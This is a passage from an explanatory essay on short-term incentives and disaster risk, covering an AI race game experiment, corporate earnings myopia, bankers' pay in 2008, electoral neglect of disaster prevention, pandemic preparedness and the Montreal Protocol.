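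The experiment doesn't test Tan's cancellation because the risk was private. A loss that falls only on the winner doesn't cancel out, which is why Tan proposes making whoever deploys first liable for the danger. By that reasoning, a higher maximum risk should have held these players back, but it did so only slightly, if at all. A shared loss might restrain people even less, or more if they cared about ruining the other player. None of the experiments described here combined a race with a shared disaster.

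The rival's behaviour was a better predictor of unsafe play. The odds of an unsafe move roughly doubled if the rival had just made one. Fernández Domingos and Han found this in exploratory analysis, after the registered predictions had failed, so it needs a fresh test. In another of their analyses, which allowed for some pairs being more reckless than others from the start, the odds rose by only about a third, and the result just missed statistical significance.

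The evidence is weaker still for the claim in the paper's title, that falling behind leads to unsafe play. When both players had just played safe, being a step further ahead lowered the odds of an unsafe move by about a quarter, but this result was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. After a player's own unsafe move, the pattern reversed, and those who were ahead were slightly more likely to play unsafe again.

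## Do companies sacrifice the long term, and does that cause disasters?

Unlike the players in the AI race experiment, who answered to nobody, the managers of a listed company answer to investors, who see its profits every three months and can sell their shares the same day. Čapek's mock historian joked about quarterly statistics in 1936, and critics have long suspected that such figures lead companies to neglect research, staff and maintenance.

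Many economists doubted that companies sacrifice the long term, because the claim seems to require gullible investors. If investors know that a company has sacrificed future profits to raise this year's, its share price will fall, so a manager who wants a high share price will avoid doing this.

### Inflating profits without fooling anyone

Stein (1989), in *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms*, showed that managers can be stuck sacrificing the long term even when investors expect them to. In his model, a manager can raise this year's earnings by borrowing from next year's, for instance by spending less on client service and losing clients later. Investors see the reported earnings but not the borrowing, and use those earnings to predict future ones. The manager owns shares and will soon sell some at the market price and keep the rest.

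Suppose, for simplicity, that a manager owns the whole company and will sell 5 percent of the shares this year. The discount rate is 10 percent, and investors raise their forecast for every later year by 20 cents for each extra dollar the company earns now. An extra 20 cents a year forever is worth $2 today, so bringing a dollar of earnings forward adds $2 to the value of the shares. The manager gets the dollar plus 5 percent of the $2, or $1.10 in all. Next year's earnings fall, and the manager bears 95 percent of that loss, a year late. The trade is worthwhile for the manager until the loss reaches about $1.27, because 0.95 × 1.27 / 1.10 is about 1.10.

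The company itself loses from any trade that costs more than $1.10 next year. So the manager turns down investments that would return 25 percent, when the company should accept anything above 10. In general, if *r* is the discount rate, *π* the fraction of shares the manager will sell soon and *α* the weight investors put on current earnings, the manager borrows until the last dollar costs next year's earnings

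(1 + *r*) / (1 − *π*) × (1 + *πα* / *r*).

With *π* at zero this is 1 + *r*, and the manager does nothing that harms the company.

Suppose the first dollar borrowed costs $1.10 and the cost rises steadily to $1.27 for the ten-millionth. The manager then borrows $10 million every year and gives up about $11.9 million for the previous year's borrowing, so the company reports about $1.9 million a year less than if the manager had never borrowed. Investors can work this out, so they price the shares correctly.

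If the manager stops borrowing for a year, earnings fall by $10 million. Investors still assume the usual borrowing, so they conclude that the business has weakened. They cut their forecasts by $2 million a year and the shares lose $20 million in value, although the company is really worth about $0.8 million more than before.

The manager gains by inflating earnings whatever investors believe, while investors would take the figures at face value if they could trust them. Stein compares this to a prisoner's dilemma, but it is closer to the unequal version of Vaduz, in which a cautious state would keep the embargo and a seller would break it regardless.

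The manager in the example uses the right rate, 10 percent, so the cause of the inflated earnings isn't impatience but the manager's plan to sell shares soon. Stein suggests that a takeover might force a sale, the company might need to issue new shares, or shareholders might need cash. A manager who could hold every share for good would not inflate earnings. A longer horizon would therefore solve this problem, unlike the one in the ten states, but the manager may not be able to choose a longer horizon.

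The model also accounts for two facts that the economist Michael Jensen had cited as evidence against myopia. First, share prices usually rise when companies announce more investment. If managers reject every project that returns less than 27 percent, the ones they accept must be very good, so investors welcome the announcement partly because managers are so selective. Second, start-ups can lose money for years and still have high share prices. Their current earnings reveal little about their future, so *α* is close to zero.

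### What executives admit and what the accounts show

Stein warned that his theory would be hard to test, because managers will cut spending that investors can't see and leave visible investments, such as a new factory, alone. That makes it useful to ask managers directly. In *The economic implications of corporate financial reporting*, Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal (2005) surveyed 401 financial executives, mostly at listed companies, and interviewed 20. If a quarter's earnings looked likely to fall short, 80 percent said their company might cut spending on things like research, advertising and maintenance, and 55 percent said it might delay a new project even at a small sacrifice in value.

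They also gave the executives a specific case. Near the end of the quarter, a company can take on a project that returns 16 percent. Its capital costs 12 percent, and analysts expect earnings of $1.90 a share. In each row below, the project has the same return and lowers current earnings by 10 cents a share.

| Earnings without the project | Earnings with it | Average chance of going ahead |
|---|---|---|
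| $2.00 | $1.90 | 80 percent |
| $1.90 | $1.80 | 59 percent |
| $1.80 | $1.70 | 55 percent |
| $1.40 | $1.30 | 52 percent |

The drop from 80 to 59 percent is the effect of missing the forecast. The last row surprised Graham and colleagues, who expected executives to feel freer once they had missed by a wide margin. But Stein's model has no target. In it, every lost cent lowers investors' forecasts, so a company that is already 50 cents short still has a reason to avoid losing more.

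The executives said careers mattered more than bonuses. "I miss the target, I'm out of a job," one said. In the Fuqua School of Business's *Three of Four Financial Executives Willing to Sacrifice Shareholder Value*, Rajgopal says finance chiefs dislike the system but "are forced to play the game".

Only about a tenth of the people approached took part, and they were asked about a hypothetical project, so they might act differently with a real one. But people seldom invent discreditable things about their own firms. The size of the damage is less certain than its frequency. Seventy-eight percent would give up some value for smoother earnings, but 52 percent would make only a small sacrifice, 24 percent a moderate one and 2 percent a large one. In *Value Destruction and Financial Reporting Decisions*, the three researchers later argued that companies chasing earnings targets destroy more value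 than the then-recent high-profile frauds did. The survey didn't measure the sacrifices in dollars, so that comparison depends on an assumption about how large a "small" sacrifice is.

Another approach is to compare listed companies with companies that have no share price to protect. In *Corporate Investment and Stock Market Listing*, Asker, Farre-Mensa and Ljungqvist (2015) matched listed American firms with similar private ones. The listed firms invested substantially less and responded less when opportunities improved. This was especially true in industries where share prices react most to earnings news, as one would expect from Stein's *α*. The data covered around 300,000 firm-years between 2001 and 2011, according to Asker and Ljungqvist's *Public Companies Exhibit Investment Myopia*.

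The comparison assumes that closely held private firms face less short-term pressure. But companies choose whether to list, so listed and private firms may differ in ways that size and industry don't capture. Lower investment also isn't necessarily worse. Jensen thought that managers left to themselves expand their companies too much, and that pressure from shareholders stops them.

Terry (2023), in *The Macro Impact of Short-Termism*, accepts much of Jensen's point but still finds that short-termism does harm. He first compared American companies whose annual profits just met analysts' forecasts with companies that just missed. Research spending grew 4.4 percentage points less at those that just met forecasts, and growth in new patents over the next four years was 23 points lower. Spending on buildings and equipment did not clearly differ. Accountants subtract research from profits at once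 but spread the cost of a building over years, so cutting research raises this year's profits far more than cutting construction does. Chief executives and finance chiefs whose companies just met forecasts earned 3.6 percent more and were less likely to leave.

Stein had noticed the effect of accounting rules at one company, the chipmaker Analog Devices. It invested in young technology firms whose losses did not appear in its own accounts until a new accounting standard required it to report them in 1985. Its investments in such firms fell from $9.7 million in 1984 to $4.5 million in 1986, while its in-house research kept growing.

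Terry warns that his comparisons don't establish cause, since firms that just meet a profit target may differ from firms that just miss it. He uses them to build a model of the whole economy, in which managers want more research than shareholders do because it brings them prestige and a bigger empire. Boards therefore punish managers who miss profit targets, which raises the value of the average firm by about 1 percent. But research also benefits other companies, which learn from it, and customers, who pay less than it is worth to them. The resulting cut in research slows the economy's growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year and lowers welfare by about 1 percent. When Terry allowed for managers knowing which projects were good, the welfare loss fell to a little over half a percent.

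If Terry is right, much of what people call corporate short-termism is an externality. The shareholders in his model get what they want, and a perfectly patient board would set the same targets, so telling boards to think long term would achieve nothing, but subsidizing research would help. Errico, Lavia and Pollio (2023) apply similar reasoning to prices. In their model, pressure for profits leads firms to charge markups 8 percent higher, which reduces consumer welfare by 4 percent.

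### The sceptics' case

Kaplan (2018), in *Are U.S. Companies Too Short-Term Oriented?*, points out that for at least forty years people have complained that companies sacrifice the long term. Robert Hayes and William Abernathy made this complaint about American managers in the early 1980s. If it were true, the harm should have appeared by now, yet corporate profitability hasn't eroded. An article from Chicago Booth, the business school where Kaplan teaches, argues that companies can hardly have raised their profits for thirty years while sacrificing their future.

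The Harvard law professor Mark Roe has extended the argument to the whole economy. If the stock market were making American companies invest too little, he reasons, capital spending should have weakened mainly in the United States, and corporate research should have shrunk. Instead, capital spending weakened across the rich world, and American companies spent more on research.

These arguments are strong against the claim that short-termism is ruining American business, but weaker against milder versions of it. The company in the worked example loses $1.9 million every year, but the loss doesn't grow, so its profits can still rise for decades from a slightly lower base. In Terry's model, the targets make firms more valuable, and the loss falls on people whose welfare doesn't appear in any company's accounts. Research spending can also rise steadily and still be lower than it would otherwise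 have been.

None of this amounts to a disaster. Losing 0.05 percentage points of growth a year for a century would leave the economy about 5 percent poorer than it would otherwise be. Skipped maintenance is a more plausible route to catastrophe, since a company that puts off refinery repairs to meet a quarterly earnings target endangers the refinery's neighbours as well as its owners. But the best-studied disaster that people blame on short-term thinking is the financial crisis of 2008.

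### Bankers' pay and the crisis of 2008

American banks lost enormous sums on mortgages and mortgage-backed securities, and the economist Alan Blinder called poor incentives one of the most fundamental causes of the 2008 financial crisis. He compared a top banker's position to a coin toss in which heads makes you "richer than Croesus ever imagined" and tails brings a golden parachute that leaves you nearly as rich. Under what Bhagat and Bolton (2011) call the managerial incentives hypothesis, pay encouraged executives to take risks that benefited them at the expense of long-term shareholders.

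A different explanation requires no conflict between executives and shareholders. Suppose a bank has assets of 100, funded by 93 of borrowed money and 7 of shareholders' money, and can take a bet that is equally likely to gain 10 or lose 12.

| | Bet succeeds | Bet fails | On average |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Shareholders** | +10 | −7 | +1.5 |
| **Lenders and the deposit insurer** | 0 | −5 | −2.5 |
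| **Everyone together** | +10 | −12 | −1 |

The bet is a bad one, but even patient shareholders should want it, because they can't lose more than they invested. A chief executive who served them faithfully would take it too, unless he feared for his own wealth.

Fahlenbrach and Stulz (2010), in *Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis*, compared 95 large American banks and lenders. Banks whose chief executives had more money tied to the share price did no better than the others and possibly worse, although they should have done better if misaligned pay drove the losses. A one-standard-deviation increase in the chief executive's stake at the end of 2006 was associated with share returns 9.6 percentage points lower over the next two years. Banks that paid larger cash bonuses, or more in stock options, did not perform worse.

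The chief executives also lost heavily. The median one held shares and options worth more than eight times a year's pay, and Fahlenbrach and Stulz found no sign that chief executives sold ahead of the crash. Many kept options they were free to cash in. Their behavior suggests they did not expect a collapse.

In *The Wages of Failure*, Bebchuk, Cohen and Spamann (2010) calculate that the top five executives at Bear Stearns and at Lehman Brothers, two investment banks that collapsed in 2008, received about $1.4 billion and $1 billion respectively in cash bonuses and share sales between 2000 and 2008. Executives who lost fortunes on their remaining shares still made large net gains. The three therefore reject the popular story that the crash wiped out the people who caused it. In *Bankers had cashed in before the music stopped*, a newspaper article about the study, they describe the executives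 as "richly rewarded for, not financially devastated by," their leadership.

Both findings can be true, since one concerns the shares that executives still held and the other the money they had already taken out. Suppose a reckless strategy pays an executive $20 million a year for eight years and then destroys $60 million of his shares, leaving him $100 million ahead. If a careful strategy would have paid $10 million a year and preserved the shares, he would have ended only $80 million ahead, so he would have made more by being reckless even if he had known when the crash would come. If the careful strategy would have paid $15 million a year, he would have ended $120 million ahead and done better to be careful. Bebchuk and colleagues' totals show that the executives came out ahead despite the crash, but not how much they would have earned by being careful. Data from two failed firms also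 can't show whether similar pay did less harm at firms that survived.

Fahlenbrach and Stulz's result is broader, but they measured only what happened to shareholders, and a bank can serve its shareholders well by gambling with other people's money. Their finding that better-aligned chief executives did no better is hard to reconcile with the theory that executives cheated shareholders, but it fits the bet in the table fairly well. So does an earlier study they cite, which found that after deregulation the link between pay and performance tightened most at banks with the least capital, where deposit insurance made risk cheapest. The losses did reach the public, since 54 of the banks in their sample received government rescue money.

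Fahlenbrach and Stulz think the chief executives made an honest mistake, taking risks that they believed were good for shareholders. This best explains why they kept their shares. It doesn't explain why so many banks made the same mistake at the same time, and Stein's trap may have played a part in that. A bank that stayed out of the mortgage boom would have reported lower profits than its rivals, and investors could easily have mistaken its caution for weakness. Charles Prince, then head of Citigroup, told the *Financial Times* in July 2007 that while the music is playing "you've got to get up and dance". He was describing pressure from competitors, which a more patient temperament would not have removed.

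No one has measured how much each cause contributed to the crisis, but we can imagine removing them one at a time. If banks had paid their executives only for results ten years later, those who trusted mortgages would still have bought them, though a few firms, perhaps including Bear Stearns and Lehman, might have been less aggressive. Short horizons therefore seem to explain the least. If shareholders had provided 30% of banks' funding instead of 7%, the same mistake would have cost them heavily but cost most lenders and taxpayers little, and banks would have had more reason to check their assumptions. Losses that fell on others explain much of how a bad investment became a public disaster. There would have been much less to lose if bankers, investors and regulators had not shared the belief that house prices across the country would not fall far together.

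## Why do governments spend so little on preventing disasters?

From 1985 to 2004, the American federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief after natural disasters and only $195 million on preparing for them. Governments might be expected to invest heavily in prevention, since they have no share price to protect, they outlast the people who run them, and taxpayers cover part of the losses after most large disasters, as they did for the bankers in 2008. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) traces much of the gap between relief and preparedness spending to elections.

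### The official's choice

Suppose a mayor who faces an election in four years can build a levee against a flood that has a 2 percent chance of coming each year. Building it raises taxes immediately, but the chance of a flood before the election is only about 8 percent, so voters will probably have paid for a levee that hasn't been needed. If a flood does come, the levee holds and voters see no damage. A mayor who doesn't build keeps taxes low and, if a flood comes, can visit the victims and hand out aid. Yet over 50 years, the chance of at least one flood is about 64 percent.

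The invisibility of success may matter less than this story suggests. In the model in *To Act or not to Act?* (Fishman and Klunover, 2020), the risk of visible waste deters an incumbent from acting. Voters re-elect her if her decision looks right in hindsight. She loses her job only if she does nothing and the disaster strikes, or if she acts and people learn that there was never any danger. If nobody finds out whether the measure was necessary, voters give her the benefit of the doubt, because they think she may have known something they didn't. When the truth always comes out, she acts only if the chance of disaster is above 50 percent. If the chance is 8 percent, she acts only if it is more than 91 percent likely that the truth will never come out.

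More sophisticated voters do worse in this model. If they also consider what a decision reveals about the incumbent's competence, even a well-informed incumbent ignores what she knows and acts as an ignorant one would. But the model assumes that voters always vote out an incumbent who fails to prevent a disaster, and real voters are more forgiving.

### What American voters rewarded

Healy and Malhotra combined the results of the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 with records of disaster damage and federal spending for about 3,100 counties. They compared each county with itself across elections, adjusted for national swings, and counted spending over the three years before each vote.

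Raising disaster relief from $1 to $10 per person in a county gave the president's party about 0.77 percentage points more of the vote there, or roughly one extra vote for every $27,000 of relief. Spending on preparedness, such as flood control and earthquake planning, had no detectable effect on the vote, even when a project started and finished within one presidential term.

The spending was still worthwhile. Healy and Malhotra estimate that a dollar of preparedness prevented about $7.37 of damage in a single four-year election cycle and about $15 in all, after discounting at 4 percent a year and allowing for wear. On their figures, the one-cycle return could plausibly be anywhere from about $1.60 to $13. The estimate is also an average over projects the government chose to fund, and the next project would probably do less good. But even if the $7.37 benefit arrived eight years late and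 no other benefit followed, the dollar would be well spent at any discount rate below about 28 percent.

Healy and Malhotra use "myopic" in their paper's title to mean that voters won't pay for disasters that haven't happened yet. Their results don't show short-termism in the sense used here. Spending in the year before an election earned about as many votes as spending over three years, so they conclude that their voters weren't especially short-sighted in that way.

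Only relief paid to individuals, such as compensation for lost crops, won votes. Collective relief, such as money to clear debris, did not, although its benefits arrive quickly. So the wait for a levee's benefits can't be the whole reason that voters ignore levees. They may prefer a cheque to a public good because the cheque goes to them while everyone shares the cost.

### Later evidence for and against

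*The Electoral Consequences of Natural Disasters* (Taheri Hosseinkhani, 2025), a newer preprint, finds stronger signs that voters have short memories. In American mayoral races from 1989 to 2021, a disaster in the same quarter as the election raised the incumbent's share of the vote by more than 6 percentage points, while earlier disasters made no difference. The study concerns how voters respond to past disasters, and people who forget last year's flood may still care about the next one. But a mayor can expect little credit for work done more than a year before an election.

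Other work suggests that voters judge what officials do as well as events they can't control. Gasper and Reeves (2011) studied elections for governor and president from 1970 to 2006 and found that voters punished incumbents for severe weather damage but responded far more to what officials did about it.

The most direct challenge is *The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (Gilens, Mendelberg and Short, 2024), which points out that Healy and Malhotra measured votes but never asked people what they wanted. In a 2021 survey of 2,932 American adults, 69 percent put prevention ahead of relief and 20 percent put relief first. The survey also described imaginary governors who had raised taxes and cut other programmes to pay for one or the other. Extra spending on prevention won a governor about 3.3 times as much support as extra spending on relief.

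People can say this in a survey without consequence, so Gilens and colleagues also looked at state ballot measures on disaster prevention. Voters passed 82 percent of the eleven that legislatures had put on general election ballots, compared with 75 percent of measures on all topics that reached the ballot the same way. With so few measures, this shows little more than that prevention isn't unpopular.

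Both results can be right, because respondents learned in one sentence what the governor had spent, whereas hardly anyone in a real county knows what Washington has paid for flood maps. If both are, many voters want prevention but don't notice when they get it. Officials may also misjudge what voters want. *Legislators do not harness voter support for disaster preparedness*, a survey experiment cited by Gilens and colleagues, found that state legislators wrongly believed their constituents cared more about relief.

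### Short sight or distrust?

*Preventing Prevention* (Gailmard and Patty, 2019) explains this underspending without relying on impatience or ignorance. In its model, politicians know their own motives but voters don't. The voters are fully rational and certain that incumbents spend less on prevention than is good for the public, yet they re-elect them at very high rates and would punish an incumbent who spent more.

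A simplified example shows how underspending on prevention can make sense. Suppose 80 of every 100 officials are honest and the other 20 would use a levee contract to enrich their friends. If honest officials expect to lose votes by building, they don't build. Anyone who does build must then be one of the 20, so voters are right to vote that person out, and honest officials are right to hold back. Voters and honest officials would be better off if the 80 built and voters trusted them, but neither side gains by moving first. More patience would not fix this coordination failure.

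If voters are short-sighted, prevention should become more popular as its benefits come closer, and it shouldn't matter much who handles the money. If they instead distrust officials, its popularity should depend on whether officials can profit from the spending, even when the benefits are immediate.

*Who Do You Trust?* (2023) tested the second prediction with a game in which players could pay to prevent a simulated disaster. A leader knew what prevention would cost and could exaggerate it, and in some versions the leader gained if the others paid too much. In those versions, players trusted the leader less and contributed less. The political scientist Talbot Andrews, one of the researchers, gives a real example in UConn Today's *When it Comes to Disaster Prevention Policies, Who Can We Trust?*. The mayor of a small Oklahoma town asked for prevention money with few details, promised that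 a task force would work them out, and embezzled about $4 million.

The experiment shows that distrust can reduce spending on prevention, but not that it explains much of the shortfall. Gilens and colleagues found that even among people with little trust in government, a strong majority put prevention ahead of relief, and that the danger of corruption was not among the more persuasive arguments for relief. But they asked about prevention in general, and people are usually suspicious of a particular contract. In Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* (2026), Short tells officials not to fear a backlash so long as the spending "is not wasteful", but the voters Gailmard and Patty describe can't check whether it is.

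A better test would tell some voters that an independent auditor had approved a real flood project, tell others that it would be finished within a year, and see which message changed votes. It would also need a group told only that the project existed, because voters' ignorance of such projects could explain Healy and Malhotra's result without either short-sightedness or distrust.

### Pandemics before and after COVID-19

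Malhotra applied the 2009 findings to pandemics in an article for the political science site Good Authority. He argued that America was poorly prepared largely because politicians gain little or nothing from being ready.

The government had had plenty of warning. In 2005, when bird flu was spreading in Asia, President George W. Bush asked Congress for $7.1 billion to prepare for a flu pandemic, and Congress provided about $6.1 billion within a year. The effort faded as people became less afraid. The national stockpile gave out tens of millions of masks during the swine flu pandemic of 2009, and the government never replaced most of them. In 2019 the health department ran Crimson Contagion, an exercise in which an imaginary flu killed 586,000 Americans, and it exposed confusion over who was in charge.

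The United States already had many plans when the outbreak began. Glock (2022) lists a national action plan on health security, a biodefense strategy that Congress had demanded, a separate health security strategy, a homeland security plan and a joint plan with Canada and Mexico. Congress had also passed a pandemic preparedness act a few months earlier.

COVID-19 killed more than a million Americans, and Congress provided about $4.6 trillion for the response and for economic relief. In September 2021 the White House proposed a preparedness plan costing $65.3 billion over seven to ten years. On the budget figures alone, the plan would pay for itself if it lowered the chance of another expense that large by 1.4 percentage points. In 2022 the administration asked for $88.2 billion over five years, and Congress did not provide it.

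Some existing preparations then lapsed. Much of the 2019 act expired in September 2023, and two years later Congress had still not passed a full renewal. The permanent White House office for pandemic preparedness that Congress created in 2022 had no staff by the middle of 2025. In August 2025 the health department announced it was ending 22 projects, worth almost $500 million, on mRNA vaccines, the type that manufacturers had produced fastest against COVID-19. It said the vaccines did not work well enough against respiratory infections, so impatience is not the obvious explanation for that decision. The United States left the World Health Organization in January 2026.

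Galanis, Ricchiuti and Tippet (2026), in *Focusing Attention, Defocusing Policy*, offer one reason why a disaster may not lead to prevention. In their model of climate disasters, a catastrophe convinces voters that the risk is serious, but it also destroys output, and rebuilding uses up money. A shortage of money can hardly be the main reason here, because the 2021 plan would have cost about a seventieth of what Congress had already provided for COVID-19.

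Public indifference doesn't explain the low spending well either. In the 2021 survey, even most Trump voters and most people who distrusted the government said it should have spent more on preparing before COVID-19. When Gilens and colleagues repeated part of the survey in 2023, support for more prevention spending had fallen 6.6 points on a 100-point scale, but respondents still put prevention first. Perhaps few voters knew that Congress had turned down the funding.

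### Horizon and jurisdiction

A government has a horizon problem if preventing a disaster would benefit its own residents by more than it costs, but too little of the benefit would arrive before the next election. It has a jurisdiction problem if its own residents would never gain enough to justify the cost, because most of the benefit would go to people elsewhere. The invented figures below are for measures that each cost 100. They are based on the assumptions that a tenth of the benefit arrives before the election and that countries share the benefit of monitoring for new viruses in proportion to their populations.

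| Measure | Residents' gain before the election | Residents' gain in all | Everyone's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levee | 30 | 300 | 300 |
| Virus monitoring by a country with 4 percent of the world's people | 20 | 200 | 5,000 |
| Virus monitoring by a country with 0.1 percent | 0.5 | 5 | 5,000 |

Monitoring viruses would give the large country's people back twice what they paid, so its failure to do so comes from short-term thinking. The United States is in this position if Shulman and Thornley are right that the interests of living Americans already justify much more spending on catastrophic risks. The small country is right to refuse if it considers only its own interests. An office representing future generations might change the large country's decision, but the small country needs other countries to share the cost.

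Short terms of office and divided responsibility make governments' short-sightedness worse. After a hurricane flooded New Orleans in 1965, the federal government began improving the levees and planned to finish in 1978. The date slipped to 1991 and then to 2008, so the work was unfinished when Hurricane Katrina arrived in 2005. Seven more presidents had taken office by then, and no administration had much to lose from a delay of a few years. Voters also struggle to know whom to blame when cities, states and the federal government share the work, and Taheri Hosseinkhani notes that they often blame the party they oppose.

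Even governments that plan for the long term may spend too little on preventing disasters if they expect outside help with the damage. *Towards an Understanding of the Root Causes of Forced Migration* (Cohen and Werker, 2004) models how governments prepare for disasters, and Fishman and Klunover report that in a later version of that work, the prospect of international aid makes governments more likely to underinvest. American cities and states are in a similar position. Federal relief covered 11 cents of every dollar of disaster damage before the 1988 election and 59 cents before the 2004 election. At the later rate, a levee that cost a city $100 million and prevented $200 million of damage would save the city itself only $82 million, so even a mayor who planned for the long term would have reason not to build it.

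## What has stopped countries and companies from running into disaster?

A levee mostly protects the city that builds it, but the ozone layer, a thin band of gas high in the atmosphere, protects everyone from ultraviolet radiation that causes skin cancer. A country that damages it therefore passes nearly all of the harm to foreigners. Even so, under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments have phased out 99.5 percent of the chemicals that destroy ozone, according to the Ozone Secretariat, the United Nations office that serves the treaty.

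### Why DuPont and the United States changed position

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, were cheap, nonflammable and nontoxic, so they suited refrigerators, air conditioners, foam and spray cans. The American company DuPont made about a quarter of the world's supply. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that CFCs would drift upwards and destroy ozone. DuPont disputed this, but promised in newspaper advertisements to stop production if reputable evidence showed a danger. The United States banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978. When further rules began to look unlikely, DuPont let its research on substitutes lapse.

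Even a patient company might have done the same, because the substitutes would cost several times as much and no refrigerator maker would buy them while its rivals could still use CFCs. In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. A lawsuit by environmentalists was also pushing the American government towards new rules, which might have bound DuPont but not its European competitors. In 1986 DuPont came out in favour of an international limit, which would hold back its competitors too and create customers for the substitutes. It refused to give up CFCs altogether until March 1988, when it changed its mind within days of a scientific panel's report that ozone was thinning well beyond Antarctica. Commercial interest explains DuPont's support for a limit well, but its decision to give up CFCs looks more like a response to evidence.

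The US government's reasons are easier to reconstruct because it estimated the costs and benefits. The Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the Montreal Protocol would cost Americans $21 billion and bring them benefits of about $3.6 trillion, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. If the United States made the same cuts alone, the benefits would still be about $1.4 trillion. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2007) concludes in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* that the treaty was not a prisoner's dilemma, because the United States and several other key countries would gain by acting whatever the rest did.

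The case for acting alone did not depend heavily on the government's patience. Sunstein notes that the government's fairly low discount rate may reflect some concern for future Americans. But if all the benefits had come a century after the costs, and a less patient government had discounted them by a further 3 percent a year, they would still have been worth about $71 billion, more than three times the cost. The costs would have exceeded the benefits only with a much steeper discount, such as a further 5 percent a year.

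### Making it better to join

For some countries, giving up CFCs on their own was not worthwhile. A poor country that wanted cheap refrigerators had good reason to use CFCs, and its own share of the damage was small. If such countries had stayed out of an agreement to cut CFCs, the factories could have moved there.

The treaty dealt with this in two ways. Members stopped trading CFCs, and later some products containing them, with countries that hadn't joined. From 1990, richer members also paid poorer members' extra costs through a Multilateral Fund. Poorer members had ten more years to make their cuts. *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail*, an article from Inside Climate News, describes how this affected India, which had planned to produce more CFCs. India joined in 1992, as the market open to it shrank and the members promised to help pay for the change.

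Here is an example, with invented numbers, of how the two measures work together. Suppose that using CFCs is worth 6 to a country, and that losing all foreign trade in these goods would do it 10 worth of harm. A country that stays out of the treaty loses its trade with members, and a country that joins loses its trade with non-members.

| Share of the market inside the treaty | Stay out | Join | Join and receive a payment of 4 |
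|---|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | +1 | −5 | −1 |
| 70 percent | −1 | −3 | +1 |
| 90 percent | −3 | −1 | +3 |

Without the payment, a country does better by joining once more than 80 percent of the market is inside the treaty. The payment lowers that threshold to 60 percent, which makes it easier to reach the outcome where everyone joins. The trade rule turns a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, in which each country prefers to join if enough others do. The real treaty, the Montreal Protocol, took effect only after countries that used two thirds of the world's CFCs had ratified it, so no early member had to cut itself off from most of the market.

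Such a threat works only if members are willing to carry it out. They were willing because few products contained CFCs and each member's own chemical industry benefited from shutting out competitors in countries outside the treaty. Barrett (2009), in *Negotiating the Next Climate Change Treaty*, attributes much of the treaty's success to credible sanctions, while Sunstein emphasises what the United States stood to gain. The two explanations are compatible, because American self-interest can explain how the treaty began but not why India signed.

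### Results so far

Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987. They first agreed only to halve their use of CFCs, but soon agreed to phase them out completely, by 1996 in rich countries. Every country has joined. The World Meteorological Organization (WMO) and the UN Environment Programme sponsor a scientific assessment every four years. According to WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*, the 2022 assessment projected that the ozone layer would return to its 1980 state by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. The executive summary of the next assessment, NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026), has been published, and the core report is due at the end of 2026.

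A single year is weak evidence of the ozone hole's trend. The 2025 hole was among the weakest since 1992, according to WMO (2026), while NOAA (2026), the American agency that monitors the atmosphere, ranks the 2026 hole as the seventh-largest in 48 years. An unusually strong ring of polar winds enlarged it. The hole would have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger if the air had held as much of the ozone-depleting chemicals as it did in 2000.

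Outsiders have caught cheating on the CFC ban. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one CFC had been rising for about five years, although governments were reporting almost no production. Air samples from South Korea and Japan pointed to eastern China as a major source. The Chinese government cracked down, and emissions fell. Scientists could trace the emissions without permission to enter a Chinese factory, whereas the divers in Čapek's novel drowned trying to find out what the newts were doing.

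Enforcement is weaker for HFC-23, a potent greenhouse gas that some chemical plants release. Measured emissions exceed reported ones, but governments meeting in Kigali in November 2026 agreed only to encourage countries to share data and couldn't agree on how to run new monitoring stations. They also set the fund for 2027–2029 at $695 million, including $335 million left unspent from earlier years. Experts had estimated that poorer countries would need $1.2 billion to $1.7 billion, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *OEWG48* (2026), a note on talks held that July.

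### Climate treaties without a penalty for staying out

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 required rich countries to cut greenhouse gases but set no comparable requirement for poorer ones. Countries that stayed out lost no trade. Barrett explains that the treaty needed ratification by 55 countries, including enough industrial ones to account for 55 percent of that group's carbon dioxide emissions, so it could take effect without the United States. The United States never ratified it, and Canada withdrew in 2011 without penalty.

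Sunstein reports that influential analyses suggested the United States would lose from Kyoto even if everyone complied. A trade ban might not have changed that, and it would have been much harder to enforce than one on CFCs. CFCs went into a few kinds of goods, but making almost anything releases carbon dioxide, so members that refused to trade with outsiders would have hurt themselves badly. The Paris Agreement of 2015 lets each country set its own target. Shortly before signing it, India announced that it would double its coal production, and other countries had no means of making it reconsider.

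Barrett points out that Montreal has done more than Kyoto to limit greenhouse gases, because CFCs also warm the planet. Since 2016 the Kigali Amendment has extended the ozone treaty to hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), substitutes that spare the ozone layer but trap heat. According to the Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026), world HFC production and consumption peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024.

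### Commons without an outside ruler

States have no government above them to impose a common rule, but Elinor Ostrom's *Governing the Commons* (1990) gives reason to think they don't always need one. She collected cases of people who had managed a shared resource themselves, some for centuries. In the Swiss village of Törbel, a 1517 rule barred anyone from sending more cows to the common pasture in summer than he could feed through the winter, and the official who fined offenders kept half the fine.

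At Alanya in Turkey, fishers listed the good fishing sites each September, drew lots for them and moved along by one site every day, so each boat had its turn at the best places. A fisher who went to the wrong site would find its rightful user there, so monitoring took almost no effort.

Ostrom found that the arrangements that lasted shared several features. People knew who could use the resource and where it ended, and the rules suited local conditions. Most users could help change them. Monitors answered to the users, penalties started small and grew with repeated offences, and disputes were cheap to settle. Outside authorities did not interfere, and in larger systems small groups were part of bigger ones. She also described failures, including a Sri Lankan fishery where villagers took fair turns but couldn't keep out newcomers with more nets. Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás (2010) reviewed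 91 studies and found that most of the evidence supported her conclusions.

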